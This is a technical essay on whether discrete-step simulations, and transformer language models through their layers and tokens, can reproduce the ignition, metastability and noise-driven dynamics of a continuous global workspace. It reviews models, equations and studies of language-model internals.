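Someone who claims that a stepwise system has the same dynamics as a continuous workspace should check the shortest time constant first, because h is the step length relative to a time constant. The 2005 model has many time constants, so with steps of 1 millisecond, h would be 0.1 for its membranes and 0.025 for the decay of the slow feedback current, but 2 for the onset of the fast current that carries signals upwards. A step short enough for the feedback would be far too long for the signal that triggers it, unless the program solved that part exactly.

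The most direct test is to run the model again with a smaller step. *A canonical neural mechanism for behavioral variability* used steps of 0.1 milliseconds and confirmed its results with smaller ones. The comparison has to include whatever the claim is about, and average firing rates are not enough, as the example of polychronous groups showed. For ignition, that means comparing the weakest and shortest stimulus that triggers it, how long ignition takes near the threshold, and how long the activity lasts afterwards. For selection, it means starting two contents at nearly equal strength, changing the order of the updates, and checking whether the same one is selected.

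In large spiking networks, individual spikes will differ between any two programs, so the comparison has to be statistical. *Limits to high-speed simulations of spiking neural networks using general-purpose computers* compared the intervals between spikes in one network as simulated by four programs. NEST and Neuron differed from each other no more than two samples from the same program did. The other two programs, which used less precise methods, differed more, both from these and from each other. A builder could sensibly apply the same standard to two step sizes, checking that their spike intervals and ignition times differ no more than those of two samples taken at the same step size.

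These tests assume an underlying differential equation. The 1998 Stroop model has none, and neither does a machine designed from the start to work in steps, so their builders have no smaller step to try. They would have to compare the machine with the brain, or with a continuous model of it, and say how much time one update is supposed to represent. They could then measure how fast the machine leaves its threshold and how fast it settles once ignited. If matching these two speeds requires different update lengths, as happened with the pool at h = 1, the machine may have the right attractors, but it does not change over time in the same way as the brain or the continuous model.

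## Metastability, noise and finite precision

The pool in the earlier calculations had no noise, so once ignited it stayed ignited. Neurons are noisy, and noise can drive activity away from an attractor. A stepwise system meant to match a brain therefore has to match how long states last as well as which states exist. People who doubt that a digital system can do this also point out that computers store numbers with limited precision, and that some continuous processes may be impossible to compute.

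### Two meanings of metastability

So far, "metastability" has meant a long but limited stay near one pattern of activity, which is one of the word's two main uses in neuroscience. *Dynamical properties and mechanisms of metastability* (Rossi, Budzinski and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise by defining regions of possible states where a system is very likely to stay over a given period. Noise may eventually push the system out. The system can also leave without noise if the region surrounds a saddle, a state that attracts from some directions and repels in others. A ball rolling down a ridge to a mountain pass slows down there before it falls into a valley.

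The other meaning is partial coordination. *Multistability and metastability* defines it as two tendencies at once, one for the parts of a system to couple together and one for them to behave independently. The idea comes partly from experiments that Hancock, Rosas and colleagues, in *Metastability demystified*, describe, in which people flexed a finger against a metronome. As the metronome sped up, they switched from flexing off the beat to flexing on it, then stayed only almost in time, and finally lost the beat. A simplified equation shows what "almost in time" involves:

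dφ/dt = Δω − K sin φ

Here φ is how far one rhythm is ahead of the other, Δω is the difference between their natural speeds, and K is the strength of the coupling. The rhythms can lock if K is at least as large as Δω. With K = 1 and Δω = 1.01 they don't quite lock, but φ changes very slowly near the value where they would have locked. One rhythm takes 44 units of time to gain a full cycle on the other, compared with about 6 without coupling, and φ spends 89% of that time within one quarter of the cycle. The model has no attractor and no noise, and φ stays in that quarter equally long on every cycle.

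The term "metastability" is confusing because it has two overlapping meanings. Hancock and colleagues reserve it for systems that can leave a state without noise, and call noise-driven switching between attractors "multistability". Rossi and colleagues count both as metastable.

In work on the global workspace, "metastability" usually means that the network stays in one state for a long time. Dehaene and Changeux described the ignited state in their 2005 model as metastable, though adaptation ends it rather than noise. At one level of arousal, every stimulus that ignited the network and lasted less than 230 milliseconds produced about 230 milliseconds of activity. They compared this with an experiment by Robert Efron, in which people judged all sufficiently brief visual stimuli to last about 130 milliseconds.

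Partial coordination is also linked to workspace theory. In 2010 Murray Shanahan built a network of oscillators arranged in densely connected communities, with delays between them but no noise. Groups of oscillators synchronised and then desynchronised. Hancock and colleagues report that later work used this model to explore how coalitions of processes might compete to enter the workspace and broadcast their influence. According to *Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity*, variants of the model have reproduced statistics of brain activity during wakeful rest and anaesthesia.

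### What recordings show

The evidence for long stays in stable patterns is fairly direct. *Dynamic Computation in Visual Thalamocortical Networks* (Moyal and Edelman, 2019) describes recordings from the taste cortex of awake rats, where a taste set off a sequence of stable firing patterns. Each pattern lasted about ten times as long as the transitions between patterns. The researchers found the patterns with a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that assumes a limited number of distinct states, so the speed of the transitions is better evidence for such states than the method's success in finding them.

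In other recordings, brain states last for very different lengths of time. Rossi and colleagues note that patterns of voltage across the human scalp remain almost constant for around 100 milliseconds before they change. *The Metastable Mind* (Gozukara, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews reports of states that last from less than a second to days. In one example, groups of neurons in the visual cortex of primates alternate between vigorous and weak firing, and the current phase predicts how well the animal performs. But long-lasting states are not specific to consciousness, since the cortex of anaesthetised rats also alternates between sustained firing and silence.

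Evidence for partial coordination usually depends on a measure that Shanahan proposed. Researchers calculate how closely the rhythms of different brain regions are aligned at each moment, from 0 (no overall alignment) to 1 (perfect alignment), then take the standard deviation of this number over time. Hancock and colleagues report that the standard deviation is lower in people with Alzheimer's disease than in healthy people. But they warn that noise-driven switching or random fluctuations can also produce a high value.

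In binocular rivalry, each eye sees a different image, and people usually see first one and then the other. Moyal and Edelman cite experiments in which fast rhythms became more synchronised just before a switch, and others in which frontal and parietal areas briefly synchronised. These findings link changes in coordination to changes in what people see, but they don't show that the regions also kept their independence.

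The time spent in each state could help distinguish the possible mechanisms. Under standard assumptions, noise-driven switching gives an exponential distribution, in which short stays are the most common. Hancock and colleagues report that in some noise-free models the durations instead follow a gamma distribution, which can peak at an intermediate length. They consider this a promising test that needs more work. The whole-brain model in *Metastable brain waves* switched between wave patterns without noise, which shows that noise is unnecessary in principle.

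### How long a noisy pool stays in one state

Take the symmetrical pool again, with a feedback weight of 8 and a threshold of 4, and add noise:

τ dr/dt = −r + S(8r − 4) + noise

The noise has intensity D, meaning that over a short time Δt it moves the rate by a random amount with variance 2DΔt/τ. The pool then behaves like a ball in thick syrup that random kicks push around a landscape with two valleys. The height of the landscape at rate r is

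U(r) = r²/2 − (1/8) ln(1 + e^(8r − 4))

The valleys are at the two stable rates, 0.021 and 0.979, and the hill between them is at 0.5. The hill is ΔU = 0.041 higher than the valleys. In 1940 the physicist Hendrik Kramers derived a formula for the mean time to cross such a hill when noise is weak:

T ≈ 2πτ/√(U″(valley) × |U″(hill)|) × e^(ΔU/D)

U″ measures how sharply the landscape curves. It is 0.83 in the valleys and −1 on the hill, so the factor before the exponential is 6.9τ. With D = 0.01, the exponential is about 59 and the mean stay is about 410τ. With D = 0.02, the exponential is 7.7 and the mean stay is 53τ. If τ is 10 milliseconds, as for the membranes in the 2005 model, the mean stays are about four seconds and half a second.

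The length of a stay is so sensitive to noise because the noise intensity is inside the exponential. The pool crosses the hill only after an unusual run of kicks in the same direction, and slightly stronger kicks make a crossing much more likely. At D = 0.01, 10% more noise shortens the mean stay by about 31%.

Kramers's formula is only approximate with noise this strong, but the mean time this pool takes to move from one stable rate to the other can be calculated exactly. The equation also allows rates below 0 or above 1, which make no sense on this scale, so the last row of the table shows the result when the rate is kept within those limits.

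| Mean stay | D = 0.01 | D = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Kramers's formula | 410τ | 53τ |
| Exact calculation | 470τ | 68τ |
| Exact, with rates kept between 0 and 1 | 285τ | 41τ |

In each case, doubling the noise shortens the mean stay by a factor of about seven or eight.

### Matching the stays in time steps

To run the noisy pool in steps, a program adds a random kick to each update:

r_new = r + h(−r + S(8r − 4)) + √(2Dh) × ξ

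where ξ is a fresh random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The size of the kick has to change with the square root of the step size. At h = 0.1 and D = 0.01, the kicks have a standard deviation of 0.045. If a programmer halves the step but leaves the kicks at 0.045, the pool gets twice as many per time constant. That doubles D, and the mean stay falls from about 470τ to 68τ.

The noisy version of the 2005 workspace model similarly depends on step size, because it redraws its spike thresholds at every step. Anyone who changed the step size would have to adjust this noise before comparing how long states lasted.

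With correctly scaled noise, the step size matters much less. Even at h = 1, where each update jumps to the target and adds noise, the mean stay at D = 0.01 is about 320τ instead of 470τ, a difference that lowering D by about 10% would offset. The lengths of stay also remain roughly exponential, because after the first few time constants the chance of leaving does not depend on how long the pool has already stayed. If that chance is p at each step, the probability of staying for at least n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is almost identical to an exponential when p is small.

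The ignited state in the 2005 model has a roughly fixed duration, whereas exponentially distributed stays have a standard deviation equal to their mean. The noisy pool is therefore a better model of spontaneous switches than of how that ignition ends. A stepwise system can reproduce a fixed duration by including a variable that builds up during activity, as adaptation does. It could reproduce gamma-distributed stays by passing through several hidden stages, each with its own constant chance of moving to the next.

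Retuning does make it easy to claim too much, since matching one average this way proves little. A better test would keep the noise fixed and change the height of the hill by varying the input or the level of arousal. If the stays still matched, the stepwise system would have captured more of the mechanism.

### The argument from chaos

In a chaotic system, a tiny difference between two starting states grows exponentially until the trajectories are completely different. Most computers store a number to about 16 decimal digits and round off the rest. If errors in a simulated brain grew by a factor of e every 10 milliseconds, an error in the sixteenth digit would take about 370 milliseconds to become as large as the quantity itself. Doubling the number of digits would only double that time. A digital system therefore cannot follow the exact trajectory of a continuous chaotic system for long.

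According to Campero and colleagues, Landgrebe and Smith argue that computers cannot be conscious because consciousness depends on chaotic coupling between brain, body and environment, and engineers design computers to suppress chaotic effects. Workspace models can still look chaotic. Dehaene and Changeux describe the electrical activity of a single simulated column as "largely chaotic and unpredictable", even though the program was deterministic.

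In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, Klatzmann and Doerig answer the argument by noting that attractors restrict where a chaotic system can go. A digital version can depart from the original trajectory and still visit the same kinds of state about as often as the original. Weather is chaotic, so small numerical errors soon ruin a forecast, yet weather and climate models are still scientifically useful.

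Chalmers's point that brains are too noisy to rely on tiny differences strengthens the reply. In the pool with D = 0.01, noise moves the rate by about 0.14 in one time constant, roughly 10¹⁵ times a typical rounding error. If a workspace required an exact trajectory, ordinary noise would destroy it too.

But the reply doesn't work for every chaotic system, because rounding can also ruin long-run statistics. One example is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and subtracts 1 if the result is 1 or more. From almost any starting point, the exact sequence keeps wandering over the whole interval. On an ordinary computer, each doubling discards a binary digit, so a typical stored number reaches 0 after about 53 updates and stays there. Adding a tiny random number at each step fixes this, but the programmer has to know about the problem.

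A digital simulation can also get the statistics within each attractor right but end up at the wrong attractor. *Fractal basins as a mechanism for the nimble brain* describes a model network based on human brain anatomy in which the basins of several attractors are finely mingled. In such a system, an error of size ε could change the outcome for a share of starting points roughly proportional to ε^α. If the boundary between basins is smooth, α is 1 and sixteen-digit precision leaves almost no starting points uncertain. If α were 0.1 and the constant of proportionality 1, about 2.5% would remain uncertain, and a tenfold gain in precision would reduce this by only a fifth. The paper presents mingled basins as a possible explanation of how brains switch patterns quickly, not as an objection to computers. In a noisy brain, the outcome near such a boundary would be uncertain anyway, so a digital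 system would need to match the probability of each outcome rather than the actual outcome on each occasion.

The climate comparison needs another adjustment for brief events such as ignition. Rossi and colleagues describe systems that behave chaotically for a long time and then settle permanently into a resting state, so their long-run average describes only the resting state. For ignition, the useful statistics come from repeated trials and include how often a given stimulus triggers ignition and how long the activity takes to rise and fall.

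Finally, the reply would fail if consciousness depended on the exact trajectory. Klatzmann and Doerig mention the weaker possibility that a system is conscious only when it is at the right location on its chaotic attractor. Researchers could test that prediction, but it would not by itself rule out conscious computers, because a digital system might visit the same location at other times.

### Processes that no program can compute

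Chaotic systems take a lot of computation to predict, but a program with enough digits of precision could still follow many chaotic equations for any chosen length of time. A more radical argument is that no program, however precise, can calculate the outcomes of some continuous processes. Campero and colleagues cite work by the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards to support this possibility. They leave open whether brains compute anything like this and whether consciousness would need it.

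A quantity is computable in this sense if a program can calculate it to any requested accuracy. In 1979 Pour-El and Richards constructed an ordinary differential equation that has a computable right-hand side but no computable solution. The construction requires an equation with more than one solution from the same starting point. In 1981 they gave an example with a single solution, using the three-dimensional wave equation. The wave's starting shape is computable, but its slopes are not. As the wave spreads and converges, those slopes affect its later height, which is then uncomputable too.

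Neither result applies to the pool equation. Its right-hand side has a limited slope, so each starting rate leads to exactly one future, and a program can approximate that future with an error it can bound in advance. A model with chemical diffusion would need equations in space as well as time, but diffusion smooths out irregularities. Pour-El and Richards proved that the heat equation, which also describes simple diffusion, preserves computability.

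The 2005 network comes closer to posing a problem for finite precision because its neurons have sharp thresholds. If a voltage peaked exactly at the threshold, no finite number of digits would be enough to decide whether the voltage had reached it. But the slightest noise would move the peak above or below the threshold.

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag found a different route to uncomputability in the 1990s. They studied networks of graded units that all update together in discrete steps. When the connection weights are fractions, these networks can compute whatever a Turing machine can. When the weights can be any real number, some networks can do more, because the digits of one weight can store an endless list of answers that no program could produce, and the network can read them one by one. Since the networks run in discrete steps, this extra power comes from continuous values rather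 than continuous time. Even if brains had it, that would not show that a workspace needs continuous time.

The proof assumes that the weight is exact in every digit and that the network has no noise. In a run of n steps, the network can use only a number of digits proportional to n, so finite precision is enough for any run of limited length. The 1998 Stroop model resembles these networks in its graded activities and stepwise updates, but it ran on a digital computer with finite precision, as did the same group's spiking models. The ignition in those simulations therefore cannot have depended on uncomputable numbers.

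Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that even a little noise removes the extra power. Their theorem covers discrete-time systems whose states stay within bounds, whose noise spreads each state over a range of nearby ones, and which must answer correctly with a fixed margin over chance. Such a system can recognise only the input patterns that a machine with finitely many states can, because noise prevents it from reliably telling apart states that are too close together. The equivalent machine may still need so many states that no one could build it.

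The following year, Maass and Sontag showed that with Gaussian noise such networks cannot even do everything a finite-state machine can, because they gradually lose information about earlier inputs. Likewise, with D = 0.01, the noisy pool's state after 2,000 time constants is almost unrelated to whether a stimulus ignited it at the start.

The noisy pool fits Maass and Orponen's assumptions if it runs in steps and its rate stays within bounds. The deterministic 2005 model does not, since it has no noise. The noisy version of that model comes closer, but its noise affects the spike thresholds rather than every part of the network's state. To apply the assumptions to a brain, one would have to sample its activity at regular intervals and show that noise reaches all the quantities that matter. Someone who thinks that a workspace depends on Siegelmann's kind of computation would need to find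 a quantity in the brain that noise does not disturb in any decimal place. Such a quantity is very unlikely to exist in warm tissue, where ions and molecules constantly collide.

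## Whether layers and tokens can play the part of time

The simulations in earlier sections imitate neurons, so each step stands for a stretch of time in a brain. A language model such as Claude also works in steps, but its designers did not intend them to represent anything in a brain. To look for ignition in such a model, a researcher must first choose which steps to treat as moments in time.

### Two orders of processing

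A language model handles text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most language models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of layers. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token, and each layer adds something to it:

x_new(t) = x(t) + f_ℓ(x(1), …, x(t))

Here x(t) is the vector for token t, and f_ℓ is what layer ℓ computes from the vectors of that token and all earlier ones. A mechanism called attention sets how much each earlier token contributes. After the last layer, the model picks the next token, adds it to the sequence and runs all the layers again for the new token.

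Processing therefore has two orders, one up through the layers and one along the tokens. Layer 50 can use what layer 49 computed for an earlier token, but layer 1 cannot use what layer 50 computed for an earlier token unless the model has written the result out. While a 100-layer model reads a text, a chain of computations in which each step depends on the one before can pass through at most 100 layers, however long the text is. If the model then writes ten tokens, the chain can pass through about 1,000 layers.

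In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic paper on which Dehaene and Naccache commented, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) call the order of layers and the order of tokens two time dimensions. In a brain, the same recurrent activity refines the interpretation of what is happening now and carries the recent past forward. In a transformer, the layers refine the interpretation, and attention across tokens carries the past forward. Thinking that needs more steps than the model has layers must go through written tokens. A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries at most 17 bits, whereas a vector contains thousands of numbers.

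Gurnee and colleagues, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, looked for contents that the model could put into words. They measured how a small change to a vector at a given layer alters the chance that the model will produce a particular token, now or later, and averaged this effect over a thousand prompts. This gave one direction per token at each layer. The *J-space* consists of the vectors formed by combining a small number of these directions. If the direction for "France" is strong, the model is disposed to produce the word "France", though it may never do so. The J-space has meaningful contents only in a middle band, from about layer 38 to layer 92, and swapping one for another changes the model's answers on tasks that need flexible reasoning. These properties make the J-space a candidate for a workspace.

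### An input halfway between two countries

The neuronal theory predicts that activity settles on one interpretation of an ambiguous input as it enters the workspace. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues mixed two country names. A transformer's first step is to look up a stored vector for each token. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the country's stored vector with a blend

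(1 − α) × country B + α × country A

and raised α from 0 to 1. They used sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences. At every layer, they measured how far the vector had moved along the straight line from its value for pure B to its value for pure A. This share is 0 at one end of the sweep and 1 at the other by construction, so the information lies in what happens between.

In the early layers, the share rose smoothly and roughly in proportion to α. From about layer 38, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched sharply at a threshold value of α. This measurement does not use the J-space, so it is independent evidence that something changes at the layer where the J-space begins to have contents. The names appeared in the J-space a few layers into the model when the input was unambiguous, but only by layer 38 when it was maximally ambiguous. Similarly, the pool of neurons takes longest to ignite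 when its starting rate is only just above the threshold.

Gurnee and colleagues also measured the change in α needed to move the share from 10% to 90%. This width fell steeply between about layers 21 and 42. For the part of the vector inside the J-space, the width was somewhat smaller than for the rest and reached its minimum at an earlier layer.

For one experiment, the published paper gives layers 38 to 54 and 75 to 92, while an earlier version, described by Dehaene and Naccache, gives 9 to 13 and 18 to 22. The numbers differ by a constant factor of about 4.2, so the published ones are probably percentages of the model's depth, measured about every 4%. If so, the sharpening took about a fifth of the depth, and the experiment sampled it at only five or six points. The switch is sudden as the input changes, but the data give less information about how suddenly it develops from one layer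 to the next.

For each pair of countries, the researchers then found the α that was most ambiguous on average and looked at individual sentences. In early layers, the shares clustered around 0.5. About halfway through the model, the shares for the J-space part had two peaks, near 0 and near 1, while many of the shares for the rest of the vector were still close to 0.5. By the middle of the workspace band, the shares for both parts had two peaks.

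This resembles the two clusters of late brain responses that Sergent and colleagues found for sounds at the threshold of hearing, but the variation has a different source. Their participants heard the same sound at the same loudness many times, whereas the language model's trials differ in the surrounding sentence. A sentence can shift the threshold, so a blend that is balanced on average will be above the threshold in some sentences and below it in others. Suppose that thresholds vary between sentences with a standard deviation of 0.1 and that the switch has a width of 0.05. Then only about a fifth of sentences will give a share between 10% and 90%. A sharp switch with varying thresholds produces two peaks, so the peaks add little to the evidence that the switch is sharp. The 2005 workspace simulation was also deterministic, and its variation between trials came from the network's own rhythm.

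The experiment supports a coarse description with two states, "A" and "B", and a boundary between the inputs that lead to each. It does not test whether weak content can fail to enter at all, because the blend always contains a full portion of country content.

### Depth in place of time

Dehaene and Naccache suggest that layer depth "could mimic the temporal dynamics of the human workspace". Successive layers carry out successive steps of reasoning. When a model was asked about the colour of a planet, for example, Gurnee and colleagues found "color" in the J-space first, then "Mars", then "red".

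But Dehaene and Naccache also write that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated", and they suggest further tests. One is to show the same picture at increasing contrast to a model that accepts images. The J-space content should switch on at a threshold, while activity in earlier layers rises steadily. Another is to hold the stimulus at the threshold and look for two kinds of outcome across runs. They also want to know whether one content keeps another out, as happens when people attempt two tasks at once. They wrote this before Gurnee and colleagues added the ambiguous-input experiment, and in their revised commentary they accept that the J-space quickly changes to an all-or-none representation of one possibility. The contrast test would still cover a case that the blends don't, since a faint picture might produce no content at all.

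The equation for a layer has the same form as the Euler rule, so a deep stack looks like a differential equation run in steps. The main difference is that every layer has its own weights. The condition for coarse-graining becomes

g(F_ℓ(x)) = G_ℓ(g(x))

with a separate rule G_ℓ for each layer. This matters because an attractor depends on a rule that keeps applying. A marble settles in a bowl, but if someone replaces the bowl after every roll, the marble settles only if the bowls all have their lowest points in about the same place.

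Gurnee and colleagues reply that a feedforward network, one without loops, can reproduce a recurrent network for as many steps as it has layers. The designer gives every layer the same weights. For example, the symmetrical pool with a step size of 1 follows the rule r′ = S(8r − 4 + I) and can be built as a stack of twelve layers. If only the first layer receives an input of 4, the rate of a pool at rest rises to 0.54, then without further input to 0.58, 0.66, 0.78, 0.91, 0.96 and 0.98, where it stays through the twelfth layer. The stack ignites and stays ignited, with exactly the same rates as the recurrent pool.

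Layers can in principle do what ignition requires, but the ambiguous-input experiment does not show that Claude's layers do it in this way. One layer with a steep response could turn a smooth blend into a sharp choice, and later layers could pass the result on. A transformer does this by default, because a layer that adds nothing leaves the vector unchanged. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by disturbing the vector partway up the stack. If they pushed the rate in the unrolled pool from 0.98 down to 0.80, its layers would return it to 0.92, 0.97 and then 0.98, whereas layers that only copy would leave it at 0.80. In Claude, they could push the vector partway back toward the other country after layer 38 and see whether later layers undo the change.

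Gurnee and colleagues also measured how strongly the main nonlinear part of the next layer responds to J-space directions. In the workspace band, it responds up to about ten times as strongly to these as to random directions, while before the band it responds about equally to both. Broadcast requires strong responses of this kind. Self-amplification would also require the response to strengthen the same content, which the measurement can't establish because it records only the size of the response, not its direction.

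### Blocks of layers that act like repeated steps

Trained layers may resemble one another more than their separate weights suggest. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, studied vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each one as a token. They found that the layers fall into a few groups of consecutive layers with similar vectors. In DINOv2, a widely used 12-layer vision transformer, swapping layers within a group preserved accuracy, while swapping them between groups destroyed it.

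They then trained imitations of DINOv2 that had only two, three or four distinct blocks, each applied several times in a row. The imitations had to reproduce the vectors at every layer as well as the final result. The original named the object in a photograph correctly 84.5% of the time, compared with 81.2% for the imitation with two blocks, 83.0% for three and 83.2% for four. The imitations fell further behind when the task was to label every part of an image. The three-block version scored 43.0 on that task, and the original scored 47.5.

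This is good evidence that a stack can come close to a few rules, each applied repeatedly. However, Jacobs and colleagues gave each block a signal that depends on the number of the layer it is imitating, so the rule still changes somewhat from step to step. They also found that untrained networks are easier to imitate than trained ones, which means that some of the repetition comes from the architecture rather than from training. *One Block, Multiple Depths* (2026) points out that the imitations still need several distinct blocks and perform worse than the original.

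Jacobs and colleagues also looked for attractors. The vectors keep getting longer with depth, so only their directions can settle. Images of the same kind of object came to point in similar directions, and each vector's direction moved steadily closer to its final direction. The second finding is weak evidence, because every vector points in its final direction at the last layer. In a better test, they disturbed a vector slightly and found that, on average, its path curved back toward the original one. For the image patches, a disturbance mattered less the more layers remained. But the vector that summarises the whole image, which is the nearest thing in the network to globally shared content, was most sensitive to disturbances near the end.

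The pull toward the original path was also weak. In a linear approximation of the changes from layer to layer, disturbances shrank by factors only slightly below 1. For example, a factor of 0.95 would leave more than half of a disturbance after 12 layers, whereas the pool at a step size of 1 leaves 17% after a single update. The study therefore gives the coarse-grain view more support for treating depth as a succession of similar steps than for treating the end state as an attractor.

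### Models that loop

Some models are designed to repeat the same computation. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) applies one block repeatedly instead of a stack of blocks, and looped language models do the same with a block of one or more layers. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) treats such a loop as a discrete-time system. The loop's fixed points, the states that further passes leave unchanged, correspond to the pool's resting rates. The loop can have fixed points in the literal sense because it applies the same rule on every pass.

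Trained loops often settle. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that when a loop contains several layers, each layer can reach its own fixed state. The vector then follows the same closed path on every pass, and the attention patterns also become constant. According to *Solve the Loop* (2026), the vast majority of tokens eventually reach a fixed point. Its "Attractor Models" repeat a block until the state has almost stopped changing, so the number of steps can vary with the input.

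Ignition requires at least two stable states for the same input. Settling alone is not enough, since a pool with weak feedback also settles. Many looped models receive the input again on every pass, and *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) notes that the fixed point then depends on that input. Such a loop does not need to retain any information. To test whether it can, researchers would have to remove the input after some passes and check whether the state persists, or start the loop from different states with the same input and check whether it settles into different states.

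Loops that receive the input only once are closer to an ignited pool. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that for almost all settings of the weights, the fixed points of such a loop are isolated, and that there are finitely many if the possible states form a closed and bounded set. The input affects only the starting state, so if the loop settles at a fixed point, it keeps only the information about which basin that starting state was in. An ignited workspace keeps a content in the same way and loses small differences between stimuli. The drawback is that the loop needs a separate fixed point for everything it may have to hold.

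### The Ignition Index

*The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) tested twelve language models from five families for ignition. Nine were standard transformers. Two were versions of Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of fixed size, carried from token to token. The last was Huginn, a looped model that applies the same block 32 times by default.

Rahbar weakened the input by masking tokens at random, at six levels from intact to fully masked. In each of seven tasks, a simple classifier used the model's vectors at every layer to predict a property of the sentence, such as whether it was grammatical. For each task and level of masking, Rahbar fitted an S-shaped curve to the classifier's accuracy from the first layer to the last. The Ignition Index is the steepness of this curve. The distance over which accuracy goes from 10% to 90% of its range is 4.39 divided by the steepness.

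| | Average steepness | Width that this implies, in layers or passes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformers | 130.0 | 0.03 |
| Huginn, measured across depth | 111.0 | 0.04 |
| Huginn, measured across passes of the loop | 234.8 | 0.02 |
| Mamba | 68.7 | 0.06 |

Rahbar concludes that attention produces sharper transitions because it broadcasts information globally. In a control with randomly shuffled labels, the average steepness fell from 113.1 to 11.8, so the index responds to real properties of the sentences.

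The numbers are hard to accept as measurements of steepness, however. Each implies a transition far narrower than one layer, and a model has no activity between layers. At a steepness of 10, a transition centred midway between two layers is more than 99% complete at the next layer. Raising the steepness to 300 would change the accuracy at each layer by less than 1% of the range, which ordinary noise would hide. Even if the curves were fitted to fractions of total depth, a steepness of 130 would mean a transition about 0.8 of a layer wide in a 24-layer model. Almost a quarter of the fits (116 of 504) reached Rahbar's cap of 300. Rahbar shows that the gap between transformers and Mamba remains without those fits, at 77.2 against 36.4, but these averages are also too steep to measure from whole layers.

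The study's figures do not fit together well either. Its results table lists widths between 1.9 and 85, but the formula gives widths in the hundredths. Averaging over fits could explain this if some transitions were abrupt and others very gradual, but then neither average would describe a typical transition. The average for Mamba, 68.7, is also below the values for both versions of Mamba, 78.9 and 111.5.

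A more basic problem is that the index measures steepness across layers while holding the strength of the stimulus fixed. In people, ignition shows up as a steep response to the strength of a stimulus. Rahbar treats depth as analogous to strength, but a property could become readable at one particular layer for any input, weak or strong, without any threshold. The blends of country names are a better test because they vary the input and keep the layer fixed. Rahbar's data would allow a similar analysis, plotting accuracy at a given layer against the six levels of masking.

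Rahbar registered four hypotheses before collecting the data, and most of them failed at least in part. Rahbar predicted that the looped model, Huginn, would have the steepest transitions and Mamba the shallowest. Mamba's were the shallowest, but Huginn's were less steep than the average for standard transformers. Rahbar then measured Huginn's steepness across passes of the loop and obtained the much higher figure, which supports the prediction only after the fact. Rahbar also expected steepness to increase with model size, but in the GPT-2 and Pythia families it peaked at a middle size. Finally, Rahbar expected steepness to jump during training at around step 2,000, when a well-known kind of attention circuit forms, but one model had a jump at step 256 and another had none.

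The remaining hypothesis, which is the closest to workspace theory, predicted steeper transitions for stronger inputs. The results did not consistently show this. Several models had their steepest curves at low or intermediate strength, in some cases with every content word masked, when the classifier had almost nothing to detect. Rahbar suggests that weak information arrives all at once or not at all. A simpler explanation is that these curves were fitted to near-random accuracies, and Rahbar reports that most of the fits that reached the cap came from weak inputs. The study therefore offers little evidence for ignition across depth and none against it.

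### Attention as a flow

The strongest mathematical link between layers and continuous time runs in the opposite direction from the neural simulations. There, the differential equation came first and the steps approximated it. For transformers, the steps come first, and mathematicians replace them with a differential equation because it is easier to analyse. Since 2023 Borjan Geshkovski and colleagues have studied a simplified transformer that keeps attention but omits most other parts. Every token's vector has length 1, so it is a point on a sphere, and it moves according to

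dx_i/dt = P_i(Σ_j A_ij x_j), with A_ij = e^(β x_i·x_j) / Σ_k e^(β x_i·x_k)

The product x_i·x_j measures how similar two tokens are, and A_ij is the attention weight from token i to token j. P_i removes the part of the movement that would change the vector's length. Each token therefore moves toward the others, and most strongly toward those it resembles. The constant β sets how much similarity affects this movement.

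From almost any start on an ordinary sphere, or one of higher dimension, the tokens eventually merge into a single point. When β is large, however, they first gather in several clusters that stay apart for a very long time. Two clusters of equal size show why. If the angle between them is φ, the equation becomes

dφ/dt = −2 sin φ / (1 + e^(β(1 − cos φ)))

Each cluster's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the exponential makes the other cluster's pull tiny. With β = 1, the angle between the clusters shrinks from 90 to 10 degrees in 2.9 units of time. With β = 5 it takes 18 units, and with β = 10 about 1,130. If each layer counts as one unit, two clusters at 90 degrees with β = 10 would move half a degree closer over 100 layers.

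These clusters are metastable even without noise. The only attractor is the state in which all the clusters have merged, but a stack of realistic depth ends long before reaching it. In a finite run, a pattern that would last much longer than the run can serve the same function as an attractor. This answers one objection to treating depth as time, which is that a finite stack can never strictly settle. It also shows that lasting states do not require a loop with separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons.

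The model is still far from a workspace. It uses the same rule at every moment, while a real transformer has different weights in each layer and does further computation between attention steps. The clusters consist of tokens that have become alike, and several can coexist with no winner. The equation does not prevent a weak content from joining a cluster, so contents can persist there without having been selected.

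### Carrying a content from token to token

A single pass through the layers can correspond to one brief episode at most, so anything longer has to continue across tokens. Dehaene and Naccache see token generation as a second way a language model might make up for its lack of recurrent activity, since each token it writes becomes part of its next input. When a model has no task and runs on its own output, it produces a continuing flow of words, which they compare to mind wandering.

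Gurnee and colleagues tested how contents persist by giving the model lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words already read appeared in the J-space at any comma across all layers of the workspace band, but only one or two appeared at a single layer, and older words dropped out. When the words shared a category, nearly the whole category appeared after the model had read the first few, including words that had not yet come up. In one list of eight animals followed by colours, most of the animals were replaced after a single colour.

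An ignited workspace would normally resist new input more strongly. In the simulation of the attentional blink, the first target kept the second out. In these lists, the latest category takes over almost at once, which looks more like following the input than like a self-sustaining state. But the lists don't require the model to keep an old category, so a task that does would be a fairer test. Dehaene and Naccache describe preliminary results from such a task, in which the last word of each sequence depended on the first, with a varying number of distracting words in between. Removing the J-space contents impaired prediction across the longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent.

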